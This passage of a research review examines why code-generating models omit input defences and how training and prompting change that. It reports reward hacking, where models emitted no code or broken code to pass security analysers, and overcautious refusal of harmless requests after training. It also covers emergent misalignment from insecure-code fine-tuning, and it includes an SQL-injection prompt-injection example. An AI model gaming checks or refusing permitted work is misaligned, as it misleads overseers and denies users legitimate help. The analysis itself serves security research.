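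In an actuation failure, the program works, the attack succeeds and no relevant rule appears in the code. The example again comes from SafeCoder, a function that put a user's text into a web page without escaping it. Because the model can explain escaping when asked, Patir and colleagues conclude that it failed to recognise that the rule applied. That is plausible, but they inferred the cause from the finished code, and a model that expected the text to come from the site's own staff would have written the same code.

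The outcome "secure by other means" often reflects the list of rules more than the model. The Codex agent stopped one path traversal by working out where a path led and confirming that it stayed inside the right folder, much as the careful version of the report download does. The judges marked this as non-compliant because the list specified a different method. Across all attacks on working programs, 1,100 failed even though the expected defence was missing, and 287 succeeded even though it was present. These counts are approximate because the judges' overall verdicts agreed with a human annotator's only about 82% of the time.

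Sometimes the framework provides the defence without the model's involvement. Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build the same web application in two frameworks and left the security choices open. Both agents passed 92–96% of 33 exploit tests with FastAPI but 73–75% with Next.js. About half of the difference came from protections that FastAPI adds automatically. An agent could therefore look more careful in one project than in another even if its assumptions about the caller were the same.

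### Telling the model to be careful

If models omit defences merely because nobody asked for them, a short reminder should fix the problem. The reminder that Patir and colleagues added to the prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint score on CWEval from 60.5% to 72.3%. The model's code went from failing the security test to passing it on 20 tasks, and from passing to failing on six. Since the reminder did not identify the flaws, the model must already have been able to write most of those 20 defences. But the same approach raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by less than 2 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's score on BaxBench by about 4.

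Self-criticism was more drastic. The model reviews its own program for security problems and then rewrites it. Among GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working CWEval programs, the secure share rose to 95.8%, but so many programs stopped working that the joint score fell slightly, to 57.1%. Two cases show how this happened:

- One task required the output of the system command `ls -l`, which lists files. Qwen2.5-14B removed the command and read the folder directly. This prevented command injection, but the output no longer matched what the task required.
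- Another task required encryption in a mode called CBC. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to GCM, a newer mode that also detects tampering, so the program at the other end could no longer decrypt the data.

A senior engineer might make either change after discussing it with the people who rely on the program. Made silently, it breaks their software.

Patir and colleagues also tried listing the rules that applied to each task. Compared with the plain prompt, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 points, but the joint score fell by 1.1 points because fewer programs worked. Even when given the right rule, a model still has to apply it without breaking the rest of the program.

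The Codex agent did much better, raising GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint score on CWEval from 60.5% to 91.6%. Most of the gain seems to have come from working programs being secure more often, although Patir and colleagues attribute it to better software construction, since the agent can work with files and run commands. The pass rate rose from 84.9% to 96.6%, which would have raised the joint score only to 68.9% if the secure share of working programs had stayed at 71.3%. So about 8 of the 31 points came from additional working programs, and the other 23 came from a higher secure share. The agent did not see the results of the exploit tests, so something else must have led it to add the defences. Codex adds its own instructions, tools and more steps to work in, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

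The agent gained less on BaxBench, where results depend heavily on practical details such as whether a server runs. For example, none of the agent's Ruby servers worked, although 32% did when the same model was used without the agent.

### An overflow that depends on the caller

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 500 coding requests to each of seven models, mostly older or smaller ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. They looked for flaws in the resulting programs with mathematics instead of running attacks. Their analyser, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. For 1,055 of these, an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a formula, found a specific input that would trigger the flaw. The rest matched patterns of known flaws. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which makes COBALT, so they benefit if the analyser's findings look important and other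 tools look weak.

The headline figure also combines different kinds of flaws. The analyser flagged 87% of programs for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation and 56% for input handling such as database queries and file paths. It also flagged 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography, where treating incoming data carefully would often make no difference.

One request was for a C function that "reads n integers from a file descriptor" and returns them in a newly allocated array. A typical answer contained this line:

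```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

`malloc` reserves the number of bytes it receives, and an `int` usually takes up 4. Suppose *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825. The size needed is

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4 bytes.

In 32-bit arithmetic the largest number is 2³² − 1, so the result wraps round to 4. The program reserves room for one integer and then tries to read more than a billion into it, which overwrites the memory that follows. In 64-bit arithmetic, which most servers and laptops use for memory sizes, the result is 4,294,967,300. The program requests about 4 gigabytes and gets either the memory or an error value, which it should check for. The multiplication would wrap only if *n* were at least 2⁶², which is too large for a positive 32-bit count.

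COBALT does the calculation in 32 bits, so its proof is sound for small embedded devices and for any code that stores the size in a 32-bit variable, but not for the same line on a typical server. Blain and Noiseux also built test programs for seven selected flaws of various kinds and triggered a fault in six. This shows that some of the flaws are real, but not how many of the 1,055 are.

Even on a 32-bit device, the danger depends on who controls *n*. If the caller always asks for 100 integers, nothing can go wrong. If the caller takes *n* from the first bytes of an uploaded file, an attacker can set it to 2³⁰ + 1. The request does not say which, and in Meyer's terms a reasonable programmer could make a sensible size the caller's responsibility. A model with a hostile-input default would add one line:

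```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
```

Here `SIZE_MAX` is the largest size the machine can represent, so the check works in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

The same question may explain why other tools missed flaws that COBALT found. On a subset of 50 requests and five models, six established analysers missed 88 of the 90 flaws that the solver had proved. Blain and Noiseux regard this as a failure of those tools, but they also note that CodeQL's overflow rules look for a path from untrusted input to the calculation, or for a known unsafe pattern. A function on its own contains no such path, so CodeQL cannot tell whether an attacker controls *n*, while COBALT assumes that *n* could have any value.

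Blain and Noiseux tested the same 50 requests with an explicit security instruction to guard against integer overflow. The share of programs flagged fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). Results for memory allocation hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have learned the unguarded line from public C code, where it is very common. Some models may also have treated the line as safe on a 64-bit machine.

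They then gave each model its own programs with proven flaws and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable, or 78.7%. Blain and Noiseux compare this with the 55.8% of programs flagged in the main study and conclude that models recognise flaws that they still write. Differences between the two samples weaken this comparison. The 55.8% comes from 500 requests to seven models and includes pattern matches, while the 78.7% comes from 50 requests to five models and covers only proven flaws. The review also included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, as Mistral Large did with 17 out of 17. Without a false-alarm rate, 70 out of 89 could reflect real recognition or merely a tendency to report flaws when asked to look for them.

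### Writing the threat model first

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov published a study that tried a more specific remedy on stronger models. The IT Ops Query podcast episode *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps* describes Kabanov as a former Google manager for cloud AI safety and security who founded the research lab The Weather Report. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, initiated and paid for the study. On its page about the study, *Capability Without Security*, the company says Kabanov's lab kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions.

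*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks. Some tasks were short snippets from CyberSecEval, and the rest were features in real projects from SusVibes. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation.

| Procedure | Working and secure |
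|---|---|
| Request only | 24–36% |
| Model writes a threat model before the code | 43–49% |
| Threat model first, security review afterwards | 47–56% |

Lagonsin gives the 24–36% as a share of all answers, while Checkmarx gives it as a share of the working code. If Checkmarx is right, the default joint score would be lower, between 20% and 34%.

Before writing any code for the report download, the model writes a threat model, which would take only a few sentences. It isn't told which flaw to avoid and has to work out who the caller might be, which an ordinary request doesn't specify.

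A general instruction to follow security best practice gained only 1 to 8 points on the tasks from real projects. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions. Lagonsin does not explain that drop, but long reasoning may have used up the time or text available for the work. Either way, the result suggests that threat models help because of their content, not just because they give the model longer to think.

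The threat model and the review together take four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Using the middle of each range, a secure, working program takes about 3.3 attempts by default (1/0.30) and the computing equivalent of about 8.7 default attempts with both steps (4.5/0.515). Making more default attempts is no substitute for the two steps, because the developer has no easy way to tell which of the working programs are secure.

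About half of the tasks still failed with both steps in place. In several cases that Kabanov examined by hand, the model named exactly the right defence in its planning notes but left it out of the finished code. A Checkmarx executive quoted by Lagonsin calls this an "execution gap". The term fits those cases, but they are too few to show how many of the other failures had the same cause.

### Checks that exist only in the reasoning

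*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) counted this kind of mismatch systematically, although in very small models. It tested four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 166 passages from real requirements documents. For each function, the model had to write three to six steps of reasoning and then the code in C++. Each model did this twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt asking for secure, defensive code.

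The secure prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about validation, memory safety and similar topics from 7.1% to 18.1%. The share of functions with some recognisable check rose too, from 22.9% to 39.2%. But a mention of a check was a poor guide to the code:

| | Plain prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a check, code has none | 66.5% | 50.1% |
| Reasoning mentions no check, code has one | 12.9% | 16.7% |

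(Each figure is a share of the functions whose reasoning did or did not mention a check.)

One function was supposed to validate a website's HTML. The model's reasoning covered how to parse the page, scan it for harmful content and use two suitable libraries. But the code contained only comments and `return true`, so it would have approved any page.

Developers may well believe such an explanation. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes a study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

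The prompt also seems to have influenced the reasoning more than the task did. The increase in security language was no larger for requirements about passwords, files or user input than for the others, and the steps referred less often to specific parts of the code. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that the models add cautious language whenever they are told to be careful. A model that had worked out where hostile data could enter should add more security language for a login form than for a screen layout.

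These percentages come from a simple text search that looks for words such as "verify" or "empty" in the reasoning and for any comparison, error or similar test in the code. The search does not establish that the check in the code is the one in the reasoning, and it could miss a check in another function. Nobody verified this part of the search by hand. The models could also barely do the job, since more than a quarter of their functions were stubs and most of their files did not compile. They may have left out checks for the same reason they left out other code. The cases in Kabanov's study are better evidence that stronger models can also describe a defence and fail to write it.

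### Which explanation fits best

Lack of knowledge explains little of why the stronger models omit defences, at least against common web flaws. These models do well on Patir and colleagues' exam and usually choose the safe version of a function when shown both. Lack of knowledge may explain more of the failures in C, since every model was weakest on why the rules for C and C++ matter, and it plausibly explains many of the failures of a model like Mistral Large.

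Models clearly omit some defences because they fail to notice that a rule applies. With a reminder that gave no details, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini passed a net 14 more CWEval security tests. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) found further signs of this by deleting one phrase at a time from 150 coding requests that contained no security instructions. Three open-weight models wrote vulnerable code more often when the missing phrase expressed a condition or a qualification. Their defences seem to have depended on small cues in the wording rather than on a settled habit. But deleting a condition can also change the task. Without its second half, "return the file if the user is logged in" becomes a request for a public download.

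Reminders help much less on tasks from real projects, where many failures probably come from incomplete or misplaced checks. The agent that Zhao and colleagues tested on SusVibes usually failed even when they named the weakness, so it didn't have to notice the weakness itself. The UTF-8 check is a smaller example of the same problem.

The model may have made a different guess about the caller. This possibility matters most for a hostile-input default, but it has had the least direct testing. Kabanov's results fit it well, because a threat model replaces the guess with a written statement about who might attack. They fit a failure to notice almost as well, because writing a threat model also prompts the model to recall the relevant rules. To separate the two, a researcher would have to keep the function the same and change only who calls it. If a model checked *n* when told it came from an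 uploaded file, but not when told it came from a constant in the same program, the missing check in the original answer would look more like an assumption that the caller could be trusted than a lapse.

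## Whether training makes defensive input handling the default

Models often leave out defences they can already explain, so training may not have to teach these from scratch, but it does have to get models to use them without being asked. Researchers have tried several training signals since 2023, starting with pairs of flawed and repaired programs and moving in 2026 to rewards based on real attacks. The choice of signal matters because a model learns whatever improves its score, and most of these scores have come from tools that analyse the code without attacking it.

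### Pairs of flawed and repaired code

He and Vechev introduced SVEN in 2023, in *Large Language Models for Code*. It leaves the model unchanged and learns a prefix, a short run of numbers placed in front of every prompt. Training on programs from before and after a security fix produces two prefixes, one that steers the model toward repaired code and one that steers it toward flawed code. On the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, a family of small code models, the secure prefix raised the share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure from 59.1% to 92.3%. The loss in working code was modest. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, report that the secure prefix lowered the same model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 14.0% to 11.7%.

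A prefix is still a cue, even if the user never sees it. Without it, the model writes the same code as before.

SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues presented in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), changes the model itself. Its security data consists of 465 examples covering 23 weakness types in six programming languages. Training works as follows:

1. A program compares the flawed and repaired versions and marks the tokens that differ.
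2. On the repaired version, training raises the probability of the marked tokens.
3. On the flawed version, it lowers the probability of the marked tokens.
4. Ordinary coding requests, mixed in with the pairs, keep the model from losing its other skills.

For one pair, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

L = −Σ log P(*s*) − Σ log(1 − P(*v*)).

The first sum runs over the marked tokens *s* in the repaired version and the second over the marked tokens *v* in the flawed one. Each probability depends on the request and the code so far.

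For example, a model might be asked to write code that reads settings from a YAML file, a common text format. The flawed version calls `yaml.load`, which in older versions of the library could run commands hidden in the file, and the repaired version calls `yaml.safe_load`. If each function name is one token, and the model gives `safe_load` a probability of 0.2 and `load` a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.2 − ln(1 − 0.8), or about 3.2. If training moves those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.2.

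Nothing in this formula refers to an attacker, so the model can reach a low loss by learning that `safe_load` usually follows `yaml.`. That makes its code safer but won't help it write a safe parser for a custom format. He, Vero and colleagues reported a security gain of about 30%, again measured with CodeQL, with little loss of ability. Wang and colleagues cite that paper when they say that no earlier training method had shown strong transfer between categories of weakness.

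### Flaws provoked on purpose

Real security fixes are scarce and often messy, so *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) generates its own examples. A language model writes coding requests that are likely to produce a particular weakness. The model in training answers them, a static analyser picks out the flawed answers, and the model then repairs those. Each flawed answer and its repair form a preference pair, and training raises the probability of the repair relative to the flawed answer. The advantage over SafeCoder is that the model trains on its own mistakes rather than other people's. However, the method still relies on a static analyser, so flaws the analyser cannot detect never become training examples.

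### Written rules, then reinforcement learning

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) started from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B and gave it explicit rules to reason with. They used a related 14-billion-parameter model for controlled comparisons.

In the first stage, a model is given a list of safety rules and hints about the relevant weaknesses along with each request. The researchers keep only the answers that pass their checks and train the model on their reasoning and code, without the specific hints. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru checks whether the code is secure.

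The model soon learned to give answers with no code, which always pass the analyser. Liu and colleagues responded by giving full reward on security tasks only to answers that contain code, and 0.8 to refusals, because some requests should be refused. A refusal therefore earns more reward on average than an attempt whenever the model has less than an 80% chance of writing code that passes the analyser. To counter this incentive to refuse, they also trained the model on harmless questions that it had to answer.

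They also retrained the 14-billion-parameter model with SafeCoder and ProSec, which allows a direct comparison:

| Test | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Works and is secure (CWEval, Python only) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Answers harmless security-related requests | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
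| Code works (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Code works (MBPP+) | 68.5% | 59.0% | 70.9% | 66.4% |

PurpCode's score with CodeQL rose by 59 points, but its joint score on CWEval rose by 4. All four CWEval scores are multiples of four, which suggests that the set had 25 tasks and that the gain was one task. Later results were less favorable. Wang and colleagues measured a joint score of 30.9% for PurpCode on CWEval, and Patir and colleagues found that a PurpCode model scored about 11 points below its untrained base.

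SafeCoder's results show that a model can appear secure because it refuses requests. The SafeCoder model that Liu and colleagues retrained scored almost perfectly on CodeQL's security checks but refused about three in four harmless requests, and they conclude that its safety largely depends on refusing. The refusals may be due more to their retraining than to the SafeCoder method, because the SafeCoder model that Patir and colleagues tested scored only about 3 points lower for working code on CWEval.

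PurpCode was also not a clean test of default behaviour, because its training conversations open with a short reminder of safety guidelines and every model in the main comparison received general safety instructions. Some of the training requests are also openly suspicious. One is for code to send an email, with the instruction "Ensure security measures are not considered", and the desired response is a refusal. This teaches a model to recognise a suspicious request, which is a different skill from considering an attacker nobody mentioned. Other requests describe only what the program should do and are closer to ordinary use.

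### Removing the reminder

Wang and colleagues designed SecPI to train a model to write secure code without being instructed to. They gave a teacher model, DeepSeek R1, each security-relevant problem from KodCode along with detailed security instructions. The teacher had to list weaknesses that might be relevant, decide which applied, draft the code and revise it. They then trained the model to produce the teacher's reasoning and code from the original request, without the instructions.

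In one example, the model was asked for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. Before training, QwQ 32B inserted the name without escaping it. When told to write secure code, it trimmed spaces from the name, which does nothing to stop a script. After training, it recognized that the name could contain a script and escaped the text, although the request did not mention security.

QwQ 32B's joint score rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval but only from 18.4% to 22.0% on BaxBench, whose tasks require writing whole web servers. Both BaxBench figures are for models that had first practised the benchmark's format. On ordinary programming problems, results for the four models that Wang and colleagues trained ranged from a 2% gain to a 6.8% loss.

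They also tried telling the teacher exactly which weakness each problem involved. Prompting with this information directly produced more secure code than any other prompt they tried. It did much worse as training material, because the teacher took the named weakness as given and skipped the search for it, which is the part a model needs to learn to treat inputs as hostile by default.

SecPI has the best evidence of transfer. All the training problems were in Python, yet the joint score on CWEval's tasks in other languages rose by 4.5 to 14.0 points, depending on the model. In another experiment, QwQ 32B trained only on injection problems and then attempted memory-safety tasks, and the reverse. Both the joint score and the secure share of working programs rose each time, by at least 8.9 points from injection to memory safety and at least 24.8 points the other way. (The published table seems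 to have swapped its row labels, because it shows more programs that work and are secure than the secure share of working programs would allow.)

This is good evidence that the model learned more than a set of standard fixes, but it doesn't prove that the model learned to imagine an attacker. The teacher's reasoning lists weaknesses before ruling them out, so it may have mentioned memory errors even in injection problems. CWEval and BaxBench also consist of tasks with something to defend, so a model that reasoned about security before every task, even when writing a private script, would do equally well on them.

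GoodVibe, the method of Thang and colleagues, also aims at requests that do not mention security, but it changes only a small part of the model. The model first judges whether snippets of code are secure. For each neuron *i*, a single output within one of the model's layers, the method then calculates

score(*i*) = average of |∂L/∂θᵢ|,

where L is the error in those judgements and θᵢ stands for the neuron's parameters. A high score means that a small change to the neuron would noticeably change the judgement. The method picks the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, groups similar ones so that they change together, freezes everything else and trains on secure code. On average it adjusts 1.9 million parameters in models that have billions.

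The six base models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. The average share of programs that a small language model rated as safe rose from 35.1% to 87.5% for C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% for Java. Average scores on general tests of reasoning and coding fell by about 1%. When neurons were picked at random, the share of safe programs was 24 points lower for C++ and 15 points lower for Java, so the choice of neurons matters.

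The size of the gain depends on the judge. When GPT-5.2 assessed the programs, the C++ score rose from 46.1% to 75.5%, but the Java score rose only from 66.7% to 71.5%. Thang and colleagues did not attack the programs or check whether the same programs worked. They extended the study to Swift and Go, but they trained on examples in those languages, so they did not test whether the gain transfers to languages absent from training.

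The prompt in their main example also contains a cue, because it names the flaw. The prompt calls for a C++ program that copies a long string "that will cause a buffer overflow" into a 10-character buffer. The trained model added a size check.

### Attacks as the reward

Reinforcement learning is more likely than fine-tuning to exploit flaws in its judge, because the model keeps trying new answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well. *SecureCodeRL* shows that code can pass a security check without working. The static analyser Bandit flagged nothing in the trained model's programs, but only 60% were valid Python and 5% passed at least one test. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), which uses a trained language model as judge, compares each answer with the original model's answer. It penalises code that is much shorter or has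 lost its structure, since empty code would always count as safe.

A more direct solution is to attack the program. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, built a system called FALCON that does this in four steps:

1. A language model writes probes, which are short scripts that call the new code with hostile input. It does not say what the correct result would be.
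2. A filter rejects probes that cheat. A probe might open a secret file itself, for example, and then report that the program leaked it.
3. The remaining probes run in an isolated environment, which records what the program returned, which commands it ran and whether it crashed.
4. A set of 21 fixed detectors looks through this record for signs of a successful attack.

The crash check and the detectors were right 97.5% of the time on a set of CWEval tests with known results, which covered both secure and insecure behaviour. CodeQL was right 56.7% of the time and missed two-thirds of the insecure cases. Outside training, a language model can also judge the unclear cases. Le and colleagues leave it out of the reward so that its mistakes don't repeatedly penalise correct code.

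They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared FALCON with a static-analysis reward called REAL and a learned judge called SecCodePRM. Every reward gave equal weight to security and to ordinary tests. The scores below are joint scores on hidden tests:

| Source of the security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
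| Learned judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analysis and learned judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Executed attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Executed attacks and static analysis | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Executed attacks and learned judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. With the smaller model, the reward from static analysis or the learned judge kept rising after the hidden score had started to fall, so anyone watching only the reward would have concluded that the model was still becoming more secure.

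The same thing happens without training. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini revise its CWEval programs over five rounds, using feedback from different judges. When the judge was a language model reading the source code, its scores rose by 16 points, but results on the hidden tests did not improve. When the feedback came from executed attacks, the joint score rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The same feedback raised the share of secure solutions by only 3 to 5 points when coding agents used it on SusVibes, whose tasks come from large real projects.

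FALCON's reward can also give a program that does nothing the same score as a working program that an attacker can exploit. It withholds the security mark only when a detector registers a successful attack, so a program that does nothing gets the full mark for security and none for function, or 0.5 overall. A working but exploitable program also gets 0.5. A program that works and resists the probes gets 1, so training still favors programs that do both. But training reuses probes prepared in advance, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to resist those probes in particular. Their overall scores also combine weaknesses that the detectors cover with weaknesses that they don't.

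Two other projects from October 2026 address the supply of attacks. *AuraForge* (2026) automatically writes security tests for real software projects, so that coding agents can train on whole repositories instead of single functions. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains groups of attackers and defenders against each other and runs every exploit to confirm that it works. Before training, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly planted five to ten realistic flaws in an application. The attackers improve during training, which makes it harder for the defenders to rely on memorising a fixed list of attacks. *Peer Pressure* also keeps four other applications out of training, which is a sensible way to test whether the defenders' skill carries over to unfamiliar code.

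### Two audits of the older methods

Tessa and colleagues audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec in January 2026. PromSec does not train the coding model. It rewrites the prompt and the code repeatedly until an analyser finds nothing wrong. The audit used 180 Python tasks whose tests check both function and security:

| Share of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
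| Program does not work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Program passes all tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the 37 to 60% as a share of the "secure" programs, but the table gives it as a share of all expected programs. A second set of joint scores, which supposedly requires every analyser and test to agree, is higher than the last row. A stricter standard can't produce higher scores, so the test results are safer to rely on.

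One of PromSec's failures shows how code that doesn't work can pass security checks. The task was to read data from a web request, which the test supplied as an object with a `form` field. PromSec's code treated the request as a dictionary and crashed on the first call. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure, which was correct in the narrow sense that it crashed before doing anything dangerous. In another case, PromSec wrote good code for generating an encryption key but left out the function the task had asked for.

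The audit also reworded the requests and scored the results with SVEN's own test set and CodeQL. SVEN's secure prefix scored 93.7% on the original wording. Its score fell by about 9 points when the comments became a beginner's questions and by 13 when they asked for the opposite of good practice, such as disabling input validation. SafeCoder fell from 89.0% to 86.3% on the beginner's questions and to 80.6% on the requests for bad practice. Only the beginner's questions fairly test whether a model handles input defensively by default, because a model that skips validation on request may be following instructions.

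Reversing the comments also affected SVEN's prefix for flawed code, raising the share of secure code it produced from 35.2% to 46.3%. The new wording apparently weakened both prefixes, as one would expect if they depended on the phrasing used in training.

On the tasks with joint tests, 2.1% of SVEN's programs and 1.3% of SafeCoder's passed when the models were given the beginner's questions. SafeCoder produced no code for more than half of those questions. Tessa and colleagues count a missing program as a failure. An evaluation that checked only for flaws in the generated code would have left those cases out or counted them as safe.

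These poor scores do not show that security training hurt the models' performance. The base models were small and old, the audit capped their answers at 256 or 300 tokens, and the joint comparison leaves out the untrained models.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, do include the untrained models. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and CodeGuard+, which steers the choice of tokens as the model writes. They used five open-weight models and over 2,300 Python tasks from two collections, and scored security and function jointly on the same code. Every method except CodeGuard+ markedly lowered the joint score on the first collection, and almost none raised it on the second. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), the version of the study published at the software engineering conference ICSE, many of the methods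 reduced the base model's performance by more than half.

When the researchers applied SVEN to DeepSeek-Coder, they found that 47% of the programs that had worked but contained a flaw lost the flaw and stopped working. In three-quarters of those cases, the model had removed the code that contained the flaw. With SafeCoder the figure was only 14%, but it also broke 28% of the programs that had been working and secure. In the plainest example, from CodeGuard+, the task was to create a set of files containing random numbers, and the new version consisted of some imports and the first line of a function.

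Besides deleting code, a model can satisfy an analyser by writing a flaw in a form the analyser has no rule for. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of programs by hand and found 21 with a real flaw. CodeQL had caught two of them. Llama 3.3, used as a judge, caught all 21 but also flagged every safe program in the sample. A reward based on CodeQL would therefore miss most of the flaws, and one based on Llama would be the same for every program, so the model couldn't learn from it.

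This audit is limited too, because it used three static analysers rather than attacks, and the most common finding in one detailed breakdown was weak cryptography, which has little to do with hostile input. One of its examples of a missed flaw is a function that runs a backup script named by the caller. The task was only to run that script, so whether this is a flaw depends on who can name the script. The finding about working code is better supported because it comes from running tests.

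### What insecure training code does to other behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow coding task can change how it behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not disclose them. The fine-tuned model often wrote insecure code. It also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

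In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no harmful answers to the same questions, so the code alone had not caused the change. Plausibly, the first model learned to be the kind of assistant that quietly harms its user, while the second learned to do as the user asked.

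A model trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers, but the original model also gave almost none, so this test could not have shown that secure code makes a model better behaved in general. SafeCoder uses flawed code to train the model to avoid writing such code, so the experiment does not mean that methods like it are dangerous. SVEN's prefix for flawed code is closer to the original experiment, but anyone can remove it, and the underlying model stays the same.

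The control matters for how researchers write training requests because it shows that a model can learn different lessons from the same code, depending on what the user asked for. Code that handles a file download carefully may teach a model to obey security instructions if the request was "write this securely." The same code is better suited to teaching the model to handle input defensively by default when the user simply asked for a download page. Wang and colleagues removed the teacher's instructions to teach such a default.

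### How close the methods come to a habit

The first of the five signs of a real habit, careful code without a security cue, has the most support. SecPI's improvement came on plain requests, and the trained QwQ 32B scored 1.5 points higher without instructions than the untrained model did with the full set. Thang and colleagues measured the effect of a cue directly, and found that a sentence asking for secure code raised the untrained models' scores by about 16 points on both C++ and Java. After training, the same sentence changed each score by less than 5 points, lowering C++ and raising Java. A settled habit would produce roughly this pattern, although the scores depend on a language model's judgments. On Java, adding the sentence to the untrained models' prompts helped nearly as much as training did, since the trained models without it scored only 1 point higher than the untrained ones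 with it.

The evidence for transfer to new weakness types comes mostly from SecPI's experiment with one model. None of these studies used an invented file format, which would be a harder test because the model could not rely on a familiar library call.

The evidence on rewording and long tasks is discouraging but dated. SVEN and SafeCoder became less secure when the wording of prompts changed, and no comparable audit has tested SecPI, GoodVibe or FALCON. SecPI's small gain on BaxBench suggests that a habit learned on short problems carries over only partly to writing a whole server.

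The remaining two signs are that the check sits at the trust boundary and that the program rejects bad input instead of repairing it. None of the scores measures either one. An exploit test passes if the attack fails, whether the program rejected the input or altered it. In one of GoodVibe's success stories, the trained model was asked for a Go program that copies a user's text into a 10-character buffer. Its program cuts longer text to ten characters and continues without telling the user. That does little for memory safety, because Go already checks array bounds. If the text were an account number, the program would use a different number from the one the user typed.

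## Training models to distrust the text they read

Secure-code training teaches suspicion indirectly, by rewarding code that withstands attacks. Since 2024, several groups have taught it more directly for a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or tool result that an assistant will read. They trained models to ignore these instructions, and their experiments show both the intended and unintended effects of making distrust of input an explicit goal.

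### One channel for instructions and data

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it opens as one sequence of tokens. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that models do not inherently distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted content. Parameterised queries solved the same problem for databases.

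A LangSec recogniser could separate instructions from data if a grammar distinguished them, but natural language has no such grammar. "Beat the eggs and add salt" has the form of a command, but it is data if a user wants a summary of the recipe and an instruction if the user wants a kitchen robot to cook the dish. The words are the same in both cases, so a recogniser whose only input is the words cannot distinguish the two.

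Von Hippel and Miyazono argue in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, a 2025 LangSec workshop paper, that the danger grows when a model can use tools, which are programs it calls by writing a special piece of text. About a third of the requests through one company's model-hosting service involved tool calls. Applications typically run these tools on the same server as everything else.

In their slides, von Hippel and Miyazono give the example of a user who asks about a customer "named" `"Bob"; SELECT * FROM SECRET_KEYS`. The model copies the name into a database query:

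```sql
SELECT * FROM USERS WHERE user_name = "Bob"; SELECT * FROM SECRET_KEYS
```

The tool runs both commands, and the user receives Bob's record along with the secret keys. The tool accepts any SQL the model writes, when it should accept only a safe, predefined part of the language. In Python, the two designs might look like this:

```python
def run_sql(query):
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

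def get_customer(name):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_name = ?", (name,)
    ).fetchall()
```

An attacker who controls the model can use `run_sql` to do anything the database permits. With `get_customer`, the attacker can only choose a customer's name, but that may be a customer whose record the user isn't allowed to see.

This example also shows that a coding model writing tools for an assistant has to treat the assistant's output as outside data, because a stranger's text may have shaped it. This trust boundary is easy to overlook, but a model that treats inputs as hostile by default would write `get_customer` without being asked.

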